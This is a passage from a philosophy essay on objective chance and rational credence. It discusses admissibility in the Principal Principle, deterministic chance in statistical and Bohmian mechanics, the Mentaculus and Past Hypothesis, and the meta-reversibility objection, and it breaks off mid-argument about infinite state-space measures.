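The Basic Principle avoids the contradiction because it determines the credence directly from the grounds. The person's evidence is the set of all three worlds, and the chance relative to that set is 1/3, so the credence is also 1/3. Statistical mechanics has the same overlapping structure because it gives probabilities relative to many different coarse descriptions of a system. No version of Lewis's original formula works for laws of this kind, so the problem with admissibility goes beyond imprecision.

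Meacham offers a definition of admissibility for the cases Lewis had in mind. It groups worlds into cells, each containing all the worlds that share a complete history and theory of chance. If X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, then E is admissible when the conjunction of X and E is a union of whole cells. This makes facts about the past and about chance admissible, as Lewis wanted, but it also makes nearly every fact about the future inadmissible, however irrelevant. Hawthorne and colleagues object that the sun's rising tomorrow would then be inadmissible for whether it rains this evening. Meacham's 2005 paper had suggested a more generous definition, under which evidence is admissible if adding it to the grounds leaves the initial credence in A unchanged. That definition would make the sunrise admissible for anyone who thinks it irrelevant to the rain, but it makes admissibility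 depend on the person's credences.

### Two tests and a coincidence

Much depends on this choice of definition, as became clear when Hawthorne and colleagues used admissibility to argue that anyone who accepts the Principal Principle must also accept a form of the principle of indifference. The principle of indifference is the rule that people with no evidence either way should be equally confident of a proposition and its negation. The conclusion is surprising because many Bayesians accept the Principal Principle but reject indifference. They think a reasonable person may start with almost any credences where there is no evidence.

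The argument concerns two tests, each of which will come out positive or negative. You know that the first has an 80% chance of being positive, and you know nothing about the second. Let A be the proposition that the first test is positive and F the proposition that the second is. Hawthorne and colleagues rely on two assumptions about admissibility. First, if nothing in your evidence connects F with A, learning F leaves your credence in A at 80%. Second, if you have no information about F, learning that A is true if and only if F is true also leaves it at 80%. Learning that the results match seems to be no evidence for either result of the first test, because you know nothing about the second.

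The conclusion follows by algebra. Let x be the chance of A, and let f be your credence in F. Since F is irrelevant to A, your credence that both tests are positive is xf, and your credence that both are negative is (1 − x)(1 − f). Given that the results agree, your credence in A is the share of the first of these in their total. If this must equal x, then

xf / (xf + (1 − x)(1 − f)) = x.

Dividing both sides by x and clearing the fraction gives f = xf + (1 − x)(1 − f). Collecting terms gives 2f(1 − x) = 1 − x, so f = 1/2 if x is neither 0 nor 1. The table shows how credence in A changes for other values of f when x is 80%.

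| Credence in F beforehand | Credence in A after learning that the results agree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

Credence in A stays at 80% only for someone whose credence in F was 50%. Someone who expected the second test to be negative gains evidence against a positive result on the first when they learn that the results agree. If their credence in F was 10%, their credence in A falls from 80% to 31%, and their credence in F rises to 31%.

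Hawthorne and colleagues limit the argument to propositions that are contingent and atomic, meaning without internal logical structure. Without this limit, the argument would give a credence of 1/2 to each of "B and C", "B and not C", "C and not B" and "neither". These four exclude one another, so their credences cannot total more than 1, but they would total 2. According to *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible* (2020), a credence of 1/2 in every atomic proposition is strictly weaker than the full principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over all the possibilities.

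Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, object that the result can be derived without anything resembling the Principal Principle. The algebra supports this objection, because x could be any credence in A, whatever its source, and the result follows from the two assumptions about what leaves that credence unchanged. Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, reply that the Principal Principle and their conditions on admissibility guarantee those two assumptions.

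In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, Richard Pettigrew replies that the assumption about coincidences is false. He starts from the rule that credence in A, given the chance function and E, should equal the chance of A given E. This rule has the same form as Hall's, and Pettigrew attributes it to the philosopher Isaac Levi. On the matching definition, E is admissible for A only if every possible chance function makes them independent. The table above refutes the assumption if its first column contains chances instead of credences. A law can make two tests independent and give the second a 10% chance of being positive. Under that law, the first test has a 31% chance of being positive given that the results agree. Since this is a possible law, the coincidence is inadmissible.

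Pettigrew also shows that the conclusion of the argument fails. Any weighted average of the possible chance functions satisfies Levi's rule. Let F be the proposition that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour. Before any evidence, the chance of F could be anything from 0 to 1. A person can give more weight to the high values or to the low ones and still obey the rule, so their credence in F need not be 1/2.

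This definition is strict. Pettigrew considers a coin toss in Quito and tomorrow's weather in Addis Ababa. Rain in Addis Ababa seems obviously admissible for the toss, but someone with no evidence can't rule out a law that connects the two, so by his definition the rain is inadmissible. He accepts this, and holds that a person who gives most of their initial credence to laws on which rain makes heads more likely should be more than 50% confident of heads, given that it rains and that the unconditional chance of heads is 50%.

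Landes and colleagues think that this empties the Principal Principle of content. They imagine a windsurfer who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and that high tide at the local beach will be at 8:51 tomorrow. On Pettigrew's account, the windsurfer could reasonably be 99% confident of heads, given suitable initial credences about laws that connect coins with tides. Landes and colleagues think the windsurfer is obviously required to be 50% confident. They defend their assumption about coincidences on the same ground, as part of the ordinary standards that made Lewis's answers about the coin convincing.

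The main example is a farmer who knows that a goat about to be born has a 70% chance of being brown, and then learns that it is the identical twin of another goat whose colour is unknown. The farmer should stay at 70%, although the twins must match in colour. This verdict is right, but it depends largely on the goats being twins. Being a twin doesn't favour brown over any other colour, so it gives no reason to change. If the farmer instead learned that two unrelated goats, each with an independent 70% chance of being brown, were either both brown or both not brown, the farmer's credence that the first is brown should rise to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

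Landes and colleagues also discuss a case from Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum that points the other way. A fair coin is about to land, and a horse called Speedy is running against five others about which nothing is known. Someone indifferent among the horses has a credence of 1/6 that Speedy will win. If they learn that the coin lands heads if and only if Speedy wins, their credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/6. Landes and colleagues answer that their assumption does not apply here, because the person knows that exactly one of six horses will win, which is information about F. This is a fair defence of the assumption as worded, but learning of the coincidence still overrides a known chance in this case, because of the person's credence that Speedy will win.

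The dispute is over whether someone with no evidence about F may begin with a credence other than 1/2. If so, the coincidence will be informative for them and inadmissible. Hawthorne and colleagues reply that such a preference would be arbitrary and should not decide what counts as admissible. A person who already rejects indifference has no reason to grant that, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them. The windsurfer's complaint is stronger, but it applies only to people who are unsure of the law. Someone certain of a law that covers both coins and tides has no choice about their credence in heads given the tide, because the law gives that conditional chance.

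### Admissibility at a point in space and time

Lewis's account relies on a moment t that divides the whole world into past and future, but relativity has no such moment. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and no physical fact makes one of them right. All observers agree, however, on which events could have sent a signal, at the speed of light or slower, to a given place at a given time. These events make up the back light-cone of that place and time.

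Healey (2026), in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, makes chance relative to a space-time point instead of a moment. Only information about events in or on the point's back light-cone is admissible there. Healey reads Lewis's restriction as meant to admit whatever a person could in principle have found out by a given moment, and information cannot travel faster than light.

Suppose an atom on the Moon has a 50% chance of decaying during a certain second, and it does decay. Light from there takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Earth. Relative to a point beside the atom just after the decay, the chance that it decayed is 1. Relative to a point on Earth that the light has not yet reached, the chance is still 50%, and someone there who is 50% confident of the decay is making no mistake. The two numbers are equally correct, and neither depends on anyone being there to form a belief.

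Healey applies the idea to barriers other than the speed of light. The position and momentum of every molecule in a box of gas an hour ago lie in the causal past of anyone standing beside the box now. By Lewis's standard this information is historical and so admissible. If the molecules obey deterministic laws, the information determines everything the gas will do, so every chance about the gas is 0 or 1. Healey counts the information as inadmissible because no process available to the person could deliver it. The probabilities of statistical mechanics can then lie between 0 and 1 and still be objective.

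The drawback is that the chances depend on what is accessible from a physical situation as well as on the situation's place and time. If a device tracked every molecule in the box, the objective probabilities for someone beside it would differ from those for someone beside an identical box without the device. Healey accepts this. In his view, probabilities are objective because they are the right guide to belief for anyone in the same situation, and they don't describe a further physical quantity in the gas.

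## How a law over the universe yields chances

The gas in Healey's box can have probabilities between 0 and 1 even if its molecules obey deterministic laws. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer have a theory of where such probabilities come from, which they call the Mentaculus. They start with one probability distribution over the possible initial states of the universe and derive all the others from it, including the probability that an ice cube melts or a coin lands heads. According to Weslake's *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, they took the name from the film *A Serious Man*, where it is the name of a notebook in which a character tries to map the probabilities of the whole universe.

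### An ice cube in warm water

If someone drops a ten-gram ice cube into a large bath of water at 27°C, everyone expects it to melt, but the laws of motion alone don't guarantee it. Albert, in *Physics and Chance*, describes a rock flying through empty space under Newton's laws. Those laws allow the rock to suddenly throw off one of its particles and change direction, or to fall apart into statuettes. He argues that any deterministic theory on which large objects consist of very many small parts allows similar behavior. To explain why people can ignore these possibilities, the theory also needs a probability distribution over microstates.

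The physicists Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs supplied a simple probability distribution over microstates. Each macrostate is a region in the space of microstates, and the probability of a smaller region within it is the fraction of the macrostate's volume that it occupies. Entropy, which never decreases according to the second law of thermodynamics, is proportional to the logarithm of a macrostate's volume. Melting the cube raises the total entropy of the ice and the bath by about 1.1 joules per kelvin, so the melted macrostate has a larger volume than the frozen one by a factor with more than 30 billion trillion digits. Boltzmann and Gibbs gave reasons to think that almost all microstates of ice in warm water lead to the melted macrostate.

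Unfortunately, the same reasoning also works backwards. Suppose the cube is half melted at noon. If we reverse the momentum of every particle in each microstate compatible with this, we get microstates that are also of a half-melted cube and fill the same volume. Newton's laws allow every process to run in reverse, so each reversed state's future is the original state's past played backwards. Almost all the reversed states lead to a smaller cube at 12:10, so almost all the original states had a smaller cube at 11:50. If we spread probability evenly over the microstates at noon, we must conclude that the cube probably grew out of lukewarm water.

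Albert and Loewer avoid this conclusion by placing the distribution at the beginning of the universe instead of at noon. The Mentaculus has three parts:

1. The fundamental laws of motion, which are deterministic. Newton's laws serve as the usual example.
2. The Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy.
3. The Statistical Postulate, which spreads probability uniformly, by volume, over the microstates compatible with the Past Hypothesis and gives zero to all the others.

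Each initial microstate leads to only one history, so any proposition about the physical world, at any time, corresponds to a set of initial microstates. The proposition that this bath contains a half-melted cube at noon corresponds to the set of initial microstates that lead to such a cube. Call this set M, and let A be the set of initial microstates that lead to a bath with no ice at 12:10. If μ is the measure from the Statistical Postulate, the chance of A given M is

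ch(A | M) = μ(A and M) / μ(M).

The chance that the ice will be gone by 12:10 is the fraction of the initial states leading to a half-melted cube that also lead to melted ice. The formula works for the past as well. If A is the proposition that the cube was larger at 11:50, its chance given M should also be very close to 1, because every history in the calculation begins in a state of very low entropy, and from such a state, half-melted cubes almost always come from larger ones. Nobody could calculate these fractions exactly, but Albert says that the arguments of Boltzmann and Gibbs, with the Past Hypothesis added, make it plausible that they are very close to 1.

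He also points to evidence for the distribution from phenomena other than melting. Under a magnifying glass, a speck of dust in the air jerks from side to side as molecules hit it, and the distribution predicts the statistics of these jerks. It also predicts how often small systems briefly depart from the laws of thermodynamics, and how often a pencil balanced on its point falls in each direction. These predictions depend largely on different features of the distribution, so each tests it separately.

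If the distribution and the laws of motion are literally true, they give a probability to every proposition about the physical world. Albert says they would then be, in a sense, the complete science of the universe, covering economics and epidemiology as well as physics. The evidence so far comes mostly from gases, dust and pencils, so this is a large extrapolation. Albert presents it as a possibility worth investigating.

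### Particle positions in Bohmian mechanics

Bohmian mechanics gets the probabilities of quantum theory in the same way. One deterministic law governs how the wave function changes, and another governs how it moves the particles. The theory adds a probability distribution over the particles' initial positions, which weights each possible arrangement by the square of the wave function's size there. The dynamics preserve this form at all later times, so the theory needs to postulate the distribution only for the initial time.

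This also covers magnets that split particles unevenly. A particle's possible paths from different starting positions cannot cross, so if quantum mechanics gives the particle an 85% chance of going up, it goes up when it starts in the top 85% of its wave packet, as measured by this distribution.

Statistical mechanics and Bohmian mechanics differ in how much a person could learn. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, notes that a person who accepts either theory should use its distribution as their credences over initial states. In statistical mechanics, learning the temperature of a bath rules out some microstates and leaves credence uniform over the rest, and nothing in the theory prevents further discoveries from narrowing the possibilities further. In Bohmian mechanics, measuring a particle also affects its wave function, and the person's remaining uncertainty about the particle's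 position matches the new wave function, so the theory limits what anyone can know about where the particles are.

Meacham shows how to combine this with quantum statistical mechanics, which supplies a measure over the wave functions the universe could have. For each wave function, Bohmian mechanics supplies a measure over particle positions. Multiplying the two gives a single measure over complete histories.

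### Eight histories as eight initial states

A world with three tosses of a fair coin has eight possible histories, each with a chance of 1/8. Now suppose the tosses are deterministic, and the universe has eight possible kinds of initial state, each leading to a different sequence of heads and tails. A law gives each kind a probability of 1/8. The toy universe whose state is a number that doubles at every tick works like this if we group the starting numbers by the results of the first three ticks. The last column of the table shows the running score, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails.

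| Starting number | Results | Score after ticks 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 to 1 | HHH | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | HHT | 1, 2, 1 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | HTH | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | HTT | 1, 0, −1 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | THH | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | THT | −1, 0, −1 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | TTH | −1, −2, −1 |
| 0 to 0.125 | TTT | −1, −2, −3 |

Someone who knows only the law should have the same credences here as in the world of chancy tosses, and should change them in the same way if they learn the first result or learn that at least two of the three are heads.

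Lewis would accept the probabilities of the coin tosses as chances, but not those of the doubling universe. In his view, if the universe started at 0.3, the sequence THT had a chance of 1 from the start and every other sequence had a chance of 0. His principle then gives no reason to have a credence of 1/8 in each sequence. Someone who is sure of the dynamics knows that the chance of HHH is either 0 or 1, so the principle sets their credence in HHH equal to their credence that the chance is 1. That is their credence that the starting number was between 0.875 and 1, which the principle doesn't constrain.

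### Three conflicts with Lewis

Meacham identifies three features of Lewis's account that conflict with statistical mechanics. One is the claim that chance and determinism are incompatible. Classical statistical mechanics has deterministic laws but gives events probabilities between 0 and 1.

Lewis also held that the past is no longer a matter of chance. Meacham considers the probability that the world has temperature T1 at time t1, given that it has T0 at an earlier time t0 and T2 at a later time t2. Statistical mechanics usually gives a value between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of histories with T0 at t0 and T2 at t2 that also have T1 at t1. For Lewis, a chance must come from a history up to some time. A history up to t1 doesn't include the temperature at t2, and a history up to t2 also includes the temperature at t1, which is then in the past and so has a chance of 0 or 1.

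The running score in the doubling universe can stand in for temperature. It starts at 0. If it is 1 after three ticks, the sequence must be HHT, HTH or THH. The score after the first tick is 1 in two of these, so the probability of that score, given the scores at the start and after the third tick, is 2/3. This is the probability of an earlier event conditional partly on a later one.

Meacham's remaining objection is that histories up to a time are too crude to fix these probabilities. If we also know the temperature at a time between t1 and t2, the chance for Lewis still depends on the same laws and complete history up to t2, but the probability in statistical mechanics often changes. In the toy universe, if the score is 0 after two ticks and 1 after three, only HTH and THH remain, so the probability of a score of 1 after the first tick is 1/2. If the score is instead 2 after two ticks,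 only HHT remains and the probability is 1.

Meacham proposes letting any proposition serve as the grounds of a chance and dropping Lewis's claims about determinism and the past. If the grounds don't have to be a history, a chance no longer belongs to a particular time, so there may be no "past" for it to be settled in.

The same problem seems to arise in a version of quantum mechanics by Yakir Aharonov, Peter Bergmann and Joel Lebowitz, in which the probability of a measurement result depends on measurements made both before and after it. Suppose a particle's spin is "up" in one direction at t0 and "up" in a perpendicular direction at t2. At t1, someone measures its spin along the direction halfway between these two. Given only the result at t0, the probability of "up" at t1 is about 85%. Given both results, it is about 97%.

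A follower of Lewis can reply that the 97% comes from conditioning the ordinary quantum chances at t0 on the result at t2. Likewise, with chancy coin tosses, conditioning the chances before the first toss on the final score gives 2/3. This reply fails for deterministic theories, because all the chances at t0 are already 0 or 1, and conditioning on later events cannot change that. The conflict over determinism is therefore the most serious of the three.

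### Can there be chance in a deterministic world?

In a 1986 postscript to his paper, Lewis maintained that if the chance of heads is 0 or 1, it cannot also be 50%. He did allow determinists what he called "counterfeit chance", which is roughly the credence that reasonable people would share if they had all the evidence anyone could feasibly collect before the toss. He thought this was good enough for determinists who gamble, but that it had no place in fundamental physics because its value depends on how finely we sort the evidence.

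Schaffer's *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) contains the best-known argument for Lewis's conclusion. Schaffer argues that chance must have certain connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation, and that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can have them. The connection to possibility is perhaps the most intuitive. If heads has some chance at noon, it should be possible for the coin to land heads given the laws and everything that has happened up to noon, but in a deterministic world the laws and the past allow only one result. The connection to credence raises a similar problem. Someone who knew the laws and the exact state of the coin and its surroundings could work out the result, so it would be absurd for them to be 50% confident of heads because the chance was 50%.

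The argument from possibility is less persuasive for probabilities of the initial state. Before the doubling universe starts, there is no past to hold fixed, and the laws allow every starting number from 0 up to 1. Schaffer also argues against initial chances, but a defender of the Mentaculus can accept that every event is already determined by the time it happens and still claim that the initial state had a probability.

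Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, think Lewis's mistake was to treat every detail of the past as admissible, however hard it would be to discover. Like Healey, they get chances between 0 and 1 by leaving some of that detail out. On their account, an event has many chances at one time, each based on a different body of evidence. When people talk about the chance of heads, the context settles which one they mean, usually the one based on evidence that people in that situation could get. Someone who knows several of these chances should follow the one based on the most detailed evidence.

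They also point out that people successfully use probabilities in gambling and in many sciences without knowing whether fundamental physics is deterministic. If these uses depended on chances in fundamental physics, a casino's success would be strong evidence against determinism, which it clearly isn't. Glynn (2010) similarly argues in *Deterministic Chance* that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws even in deterministic worlds, and that the probabilities in those laws do what chances are supposed to do.

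Loewer argues that the probabilities of statistical mechanics can't merely describe what people believe. They are supposed to explain why ice melts, and people's ignorance of the positions of molecules has no effect on ice. He also thinks that "ice cubes in warm water melt" is a law, although not a fundamental one, because people use it to make predictions and to infer what would have happened in other circumstances. The laws of motion alone don't imply it. If its status as a law comes from a probability distribution, that distribution can't be a matter of opinion.

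Some people reply that anyone who knows nothing about the microstate should rationally adopt the distribution, because they should spread their credence evenly. Loewer and Meacham object that there are many ways to spread credence evenly. Suppose all you know about a particle is that its speed is between 0 and 2 metres per second. If you spread your credence evenly over speeds, you will be 50% confident that the speed is below 1. If you spread it evenly over kinetic energies, which depend on the square of the speed, you will be 25% confident. Loewer adds that a rule for people who know nothing about the microstate would give the same distribution in a world where entropy had fallen throughout history. Someone using it there would be almost certain that entropy never falls.

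Loewer's own solution uses Lewis's best-system account to defend a kind of chance that Lewis ruled out. Adding the Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate to the laws of motion makes the description of the world only slightly more complicated but much more informative. If this combination is the best system, its probabilities are as objective as its laws, and they are compatible with determinism because they concern only the initial state. Lewis thought chances had to come from rules about what happens next, given the history so far, but Loewer sees no reason for a Humean to accept this restriction. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, agrees that a broadly Lewisian theory has room for deterministic chances that are part of the laws and guide credence. Frigg (2008), in *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, disagrees, raising two objections to Loewer's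 proposal. He concludes that it can be defended against them only by treating the probabilities as epistemic, which Loewer wanted to avoid.

### Roulette wheels and slot machines

Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* defends deterministic chance differently, starting with gambling devices instead of the universe. Its example is a roulette wheel with 36 pockets, alternately black and red, each 10 degrees wide. Suppose friction slows the wheel by 50 degrees per second every second. A spin that starts at 600 degrees per second then takes the wheel through exactly ten turns, to the edge of a black pocket. Starting speeds between 600 and about 600.8 end on black, and those between about 600.8 and 601.7 end on red. The colours keep alternating in such narrow bands that almost any smooth distribution over starting speeds gives black a probability close to 50%.

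A distribution with spikes at the speeds that lead to black would give a different answer. Gallow excludes such distributions because he thinks it would be unreasonable for someone with no evidence about the speed to have very different credences in almost identical speeds. In his account, the chance of black is the credence that a reasonable initial credence function gives to black, given the true laws governing the wheel.

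Gallow derives a version of the Principal Principle from this definition. He assumes that if you learn what initial credence in a proposition would be reasonable given certain facts, you should adopt that credence when those facts are your only relevant evidence. Chances are reasonable initial credences given the dynamics, so your credence should match them. The derivation is short because reasonable credence is part of the definition of chance. Gallow accepts that this makes chance partly about us, but argues that it is also partly about the world. For example, a casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew the die was loaded.

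Gallow's account allows an event to have more than one chance. He describes a slot machine that turns a starting number into a long sequence of results. About one starting number in a thousand leads to a payout on the 300th pull. The casino rolls a die to choose among six starting numbers, exactly one of which leads to that payout. The chance of a payout on the 300th pull is 1/1000 relative to the machine's mechanism, but 1/6 relative to the die roll. Someone who knows all of this should be 1/6 confident that the 300th pull will pay out.

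A law over the universe can give the same result with a single measure. The probability of the payout is about 1/1000 given the mechanism alone and about 1/6 given the mechanism and the facts about the candidates. Gallow's method, unlike the Mentaculus, doesn't need a law about the beginning of the universe. But it applies only to systems like wheels and coins, in which small differences at the start lead to different outcomes in stable proportions.

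Gallow also warns that part of the dispute may be verbal, since someone who refuses to call these probabilities chances may otherwise agree with him. For deciding what to believe, the name matters less than whether people who know such a law should match their credences to its probabilities.

### From the law to a person's credences

Barrett and Chen formulate the rule for laws of this kind. They argue that the best physical theories usually start with a general law L, which gives a measure μ over complete histories, and not with chances for single events. As examples they give the Mentaculus, Bohmian mechanics and the Wentaculus, a quantum relative of the Mentaculus that Chen developed. Their rule is the Law-to-Credence Principle:

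Cr(A | L) = μ(A).

Cr stands for a person's initial credences, and A is any event. Someone who is certain of the law and knows nothing else should have a credence in each event equal to the probability the law gives it. In the doubling universe, this gives a credence of 1/8 in each sequence, which Lewis's principle could not do.

Barrett and Chen add a second rule, Resiliency, under which credence in A stays at μ(A) when the person also learns admissible evidence K. This brings back the question of which evidence is admissible. But if the Law-to-Credence Principle really holds for every event, it also determines what to believe given K. By the definition of conditional credence,

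Cr(A | L and K) = Cr(A and K | L) / Cr(K | L).

"A and K" is an event, and so is K. The Law-to-Credence Principle applies to both, so

Cr(A | L and K) = μ(A and K) / μ(K) = μ(A | K).

This holds whenever μ(K) is above zero. The person doesn't need to decide first whether K is admissible. We can still follow Hall in calling K admissible for A when the two are independent according to the law, but the word now only describes the result of a calculation. The rule also agrees with Meacham's Basic Principle, with the law as part of the grounds.

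A law over the whole universe covers both a coin and a witness who is right about 95% of its tosses. It therefore gives a probability to the witness reporting heads, and a person who conditions on that report becomes 95% confident of heads, as under Hall's rule. The same is true of a crystal ball, a note left by a time traveller and a half-melted ice cube, as long as the law gives a probability to the histories that contain them.

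The argument requires a law that covers everything. The law of radioactive decay gives a tritium atom a chance of decaying within a year, but it gives no probability that the laboratory contains a tritium atom or that the physicist slept badly. For most of a person's evidence K, it supplies no μ(K), so we can't calculate a probability conditional on K by dividing by μ(K). The Mentaculus would assign a probability to every physical fact that the person could learn.

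The derivation leaves out three kinds of evidence. One is evidence to which the law gives a probability of zero, or no probability at all. In the doubling universe, the set containing only the starting number 0.3 has length zero, so its probability is zero. Someone who learned that the universe started at exactly 0.3 would know the result of every tick, but the formula would give 0 divided by 0.

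The derivation assumes throughout that L is true, so it doesn't explain how evidence should make a person more or less confident of L. Another difficulty arises if L gives positive probability to histories in which it would not be the law, as best-system laws seem to do. The Law-to-Credence Principle would then require someone who is certain of L to give some credence to its being false.

The derivation also doesn't cover evidence about a person's own place in the world. Suppose someone in the doubling universe knows that the first three results are heads, tails, tails, but not which of the three ticks is happening now. They know the law and the relevant part of the history, but not whether the present result is heads. "It is now the first tick" is true at one time and false at another within the same history, so it doesn't correspond to any set of histories, and μ doesn't assign it a probability.

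## Evidence to which the law gives no usable probability

Someone who is certain of a universe-wide law sets their credence in A by dividing μ(A and K) by μ(K), where K is everything they have learned. In the examples so far, K was something simple, such as the result of a coin toss. Real evidence is harder to handle because leaving one fact out of K can reverse the answer, and because the law gives some kinds of evidence no probability to divide by.

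### Why the present isn't enough

Someone who rejects the Past Hypothesis and takes K to be the present macrostate must calculate, as before, that a half-melted ice cube almost certainly grew out of lukewarm water. A photograph from ten minutes ago showing a larger cube doesn't help, because it is also part of the present macrostate. Meacham, in *The Meta-Reversibility Objection*, notes that only a minuscule fraction of the microstates compatible with our memories and records developed from a past that matches them. On this calculation, the photograph is far more likely to be a chance arrangement of ink than an accurate record.

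Adding a fact about the past to K only moves the problem to an earlier time. Suppose the person also conditions on a large cube having been in the water at 11:30. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that the same calculation then applies to 11:30 and makes higher entropy before 11:30 almost certain. The problem recurs for any time that has an earlier one, so the low-entropy condition has to hold at the beginning of the universe.

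The person could treat this condition as evidence or as part of the law. Meacham argues against treating it as evidence, because conditioning would give it a credence of 1 that nothing learned later could lower. Yet astronomers might one day find that their data about the early universe were systematically skewed.

Meacham also argues that the low-entropy beginning can't be something that merely happened. Let N be the theory without the Past Hypothesis, and let F be the proposition that our records of the past are false. N makes F almost certain given K, so

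C(N and not-F | K) ≈ 0.

Someone who accepts N and adds that the universe happened to begin in a state of low entropy is in effect accepting "N and not-F", so their credence in this theory should also be close to 0. If the low-entropy beginning is instead a law, the chances change and the theory no longer makes F probable.

Albert also replies that the sceptical argument uses the laws of motion, and our evidence for those laws comes from past experiments. Anyone who doubts the records of those experiments loses their reason to believe the laws. Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, answers with Chen's idea that we may live in a "Boltzmann bubble", a region that fluctuated out of a lifeless equilibrium a few centuries ago. There would never have been any dinosaurs, but the physics experiments in our records would have taken place, so we would still have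 good evidence for the laws.

### Ice in a cooler

The Past Hypothesis is about the whole universe, and most evidence is about something much smaller. In *Can Conditioning on the “Past Hypothesis” Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?*, Winsberg (2004) doubts that the law can connect the two. He imagines sealing ice and lukewarm water in a picnic cooler. Someone later finds the ice half melted and infers that there was more ice ten minutes ago and that there will be less in an hour. Winsberg accepts that the Past Hypothesis explains why the total entropy of the universe rises, but the cooler is so small that its entropy could fall while the total rose.

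Winsberg thinks Albert needs the extra principle that a uniform distribution over the universe's permitted microstates produces a uniform distribution over the cooler's microstates. The principle correctly predicts that the ice will melt if we apply it when the lid shuts, but it gives the wrong answer about the past if we apply it when the lid opens again. The water and ice interacted with the rest of the world for billions of years before they went into the cooler, so any microstate of the half-melted contents is compatible with the Past Hypothesis. If these microstates are all equally probable, there was probably less ice ten minutes earlier. Winsberg concludes that the principle is false.

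One could limit the principle to systems that are not yet isolated. Winsberg replies that this turns the principle into an older one, which he calls the branch systems proposal. It postulates a new uniform distribution whenever a system becomes isolated. Albert rejects that proposal because there is no exact moment at which a cooler becomes isolated, and because he thinks one postulate at the beginning of the universe should be enough.

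Winsberg is right that the principle is false, but the conditional rule doesn't depend on it, because the rule measures sets of initial states of the whole universe. The cooler's microstates can all be compatible with the Past Hypothesis without being equally probable. For example, if a law allows a pair of coins only the states HH, HT and TT, and gives each a probability of 1/3, the first coin can land either way, but its probability of heads is 2/3.

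A defender of the Mentaculus can similarly claim that the microstates in which the ice had been growing have very little weight. This is plausible, because ice grows in warm water only if the molecules' motions match extremely precisely, and a low-entropy beginning should rarely produce such a match. But this is a further claim about the dynamics, and the rise in the universe's total entropy doesn't establish it.

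### How credible is the Past Hypothesis?

If the Past Hypothesis is a law, a person needs some credence that it is the true law and not one of its rivals. Meacham considers a rival law that requires the universe to begin in a high-entropy macrostate. Under that law, our records would again almost certainly be false.

He argues that this rival is a serious problem for anyone who derives the probabilities of statistical mechanics from a principle of indifference. On a popular version of this approach, suggested by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, credence in a macrostate depends on how little a person learns from being told that the system is in it. A large macrostate leaves many microstates open, so it gets a high credence. Meacham points out that a person learns just as little about the microstate whether a law requires the macrostate or it obtains by accident. On this approach, credence in a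 law that requires the initial macrostate P should therefore be proportional to P's volume, m(P). Multiplying this by the probability that the law gives to the evidence K, we get

m(P) × m(K and P) / m(P) = m(K and P).

The volume of P cancels, leaving the volume of microstates that begin in P and lead to K. This is far larger for the high-entropy beginning, because far more microstates lead to K by a fluctuation from equilibrium than from a low-entropy beginning. So the person should favour the rival law and distrust their records after all. Meacham calls this the meta-reversibility objection.

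A defender of the principle of indifference could apply it to accidental initial conditions but not to laws. Meacham replies that the usual reasons for the principle, such as symmetry and information, apply equally to both. He also doubts that any principle known without evidence could treat the past and the future differently, as our beliefs about ice cubes do.

Those who think the probabilities of statistical mechanics are chances can avoid the objection. The Statistical Postulate assigns chances only once the laws have fixed which initial states are possible, so it assigns none to the laws themselves. The principles connecting chance with credence therefore allow a person to start with high credence in the Past Hypothesis. Meacham sees nothing wrong with this, because anyone who learns from experience must favour some hypotheses from the start.

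Dogramaci objects that this shows only that chance doesn't forbid belief in the Past Hypothesis. It doesn't explain why the belief is reasonable, and if any coherent starting point were reasonable, so would be one that leads to belief in a flat Earth. Dogramaci also argues that simplicity can't justify our beliefs about the past without undermining our beliefs about the future. If the Past Hypothesis deserves a high initial credence because it is simple, so does a Future Hypothesis, which says that the universe will be in a similar low-entropy state as far in the future as the Past Hypothesis puts it in the past. The Future Hypothesis is equally simple, and it makes our present evidence equally probable because the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, but if it is true, omelettes will turn back into eggs.

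The two hypotheses can be equally supported without both being probable. If each has a modest initial credence, the evidence favours "one or the other" over "both", because either alone would account for the records. The person would then have about equal credence in a normal world and one running backwards. This is still absurd, so a weaker form of the objection remains. Dogramaci suggests that laws of motion that distinguish past from future might avoid the problem, but finds it odd to draw a conclusion about physics from the wish to avoid scepticism.

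### A state space of infinite size

The Past Hypothesis also solves a mathematical problem. The usual measure on microstates, the Liouville measure, is volume in the space of positions and momenta. This volume is infinite even for particles in a small box, because classical mechanics sets no upper limit on speed. Meacham showed in 2005 that, as a result, the interesting chances of statistical mechanics never constrain anyone's initial credences.

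Consider a single particle on a track one metre long. Its state is its position and its velocity, which can be any number, positive or negative. Let S be the whole state space, and let K be the proposition that the particle is moving at less than 1,000 metres per second. In units of metres times metres per second, K has an area of 1 × 2,000 = 2,000. Let A be the proposition that the speed is below 500, which has an area of 1,000. The chance of A given K is 1,000 / 2,000, or 1/2, and a person who knows only K should apparently be 50% confident of A. Meacham's argument shows that the Basic Principle doesn't deliver this:

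1. The chance of K given S is m(K) / m(S) = 2,000 / ∞ = 0.
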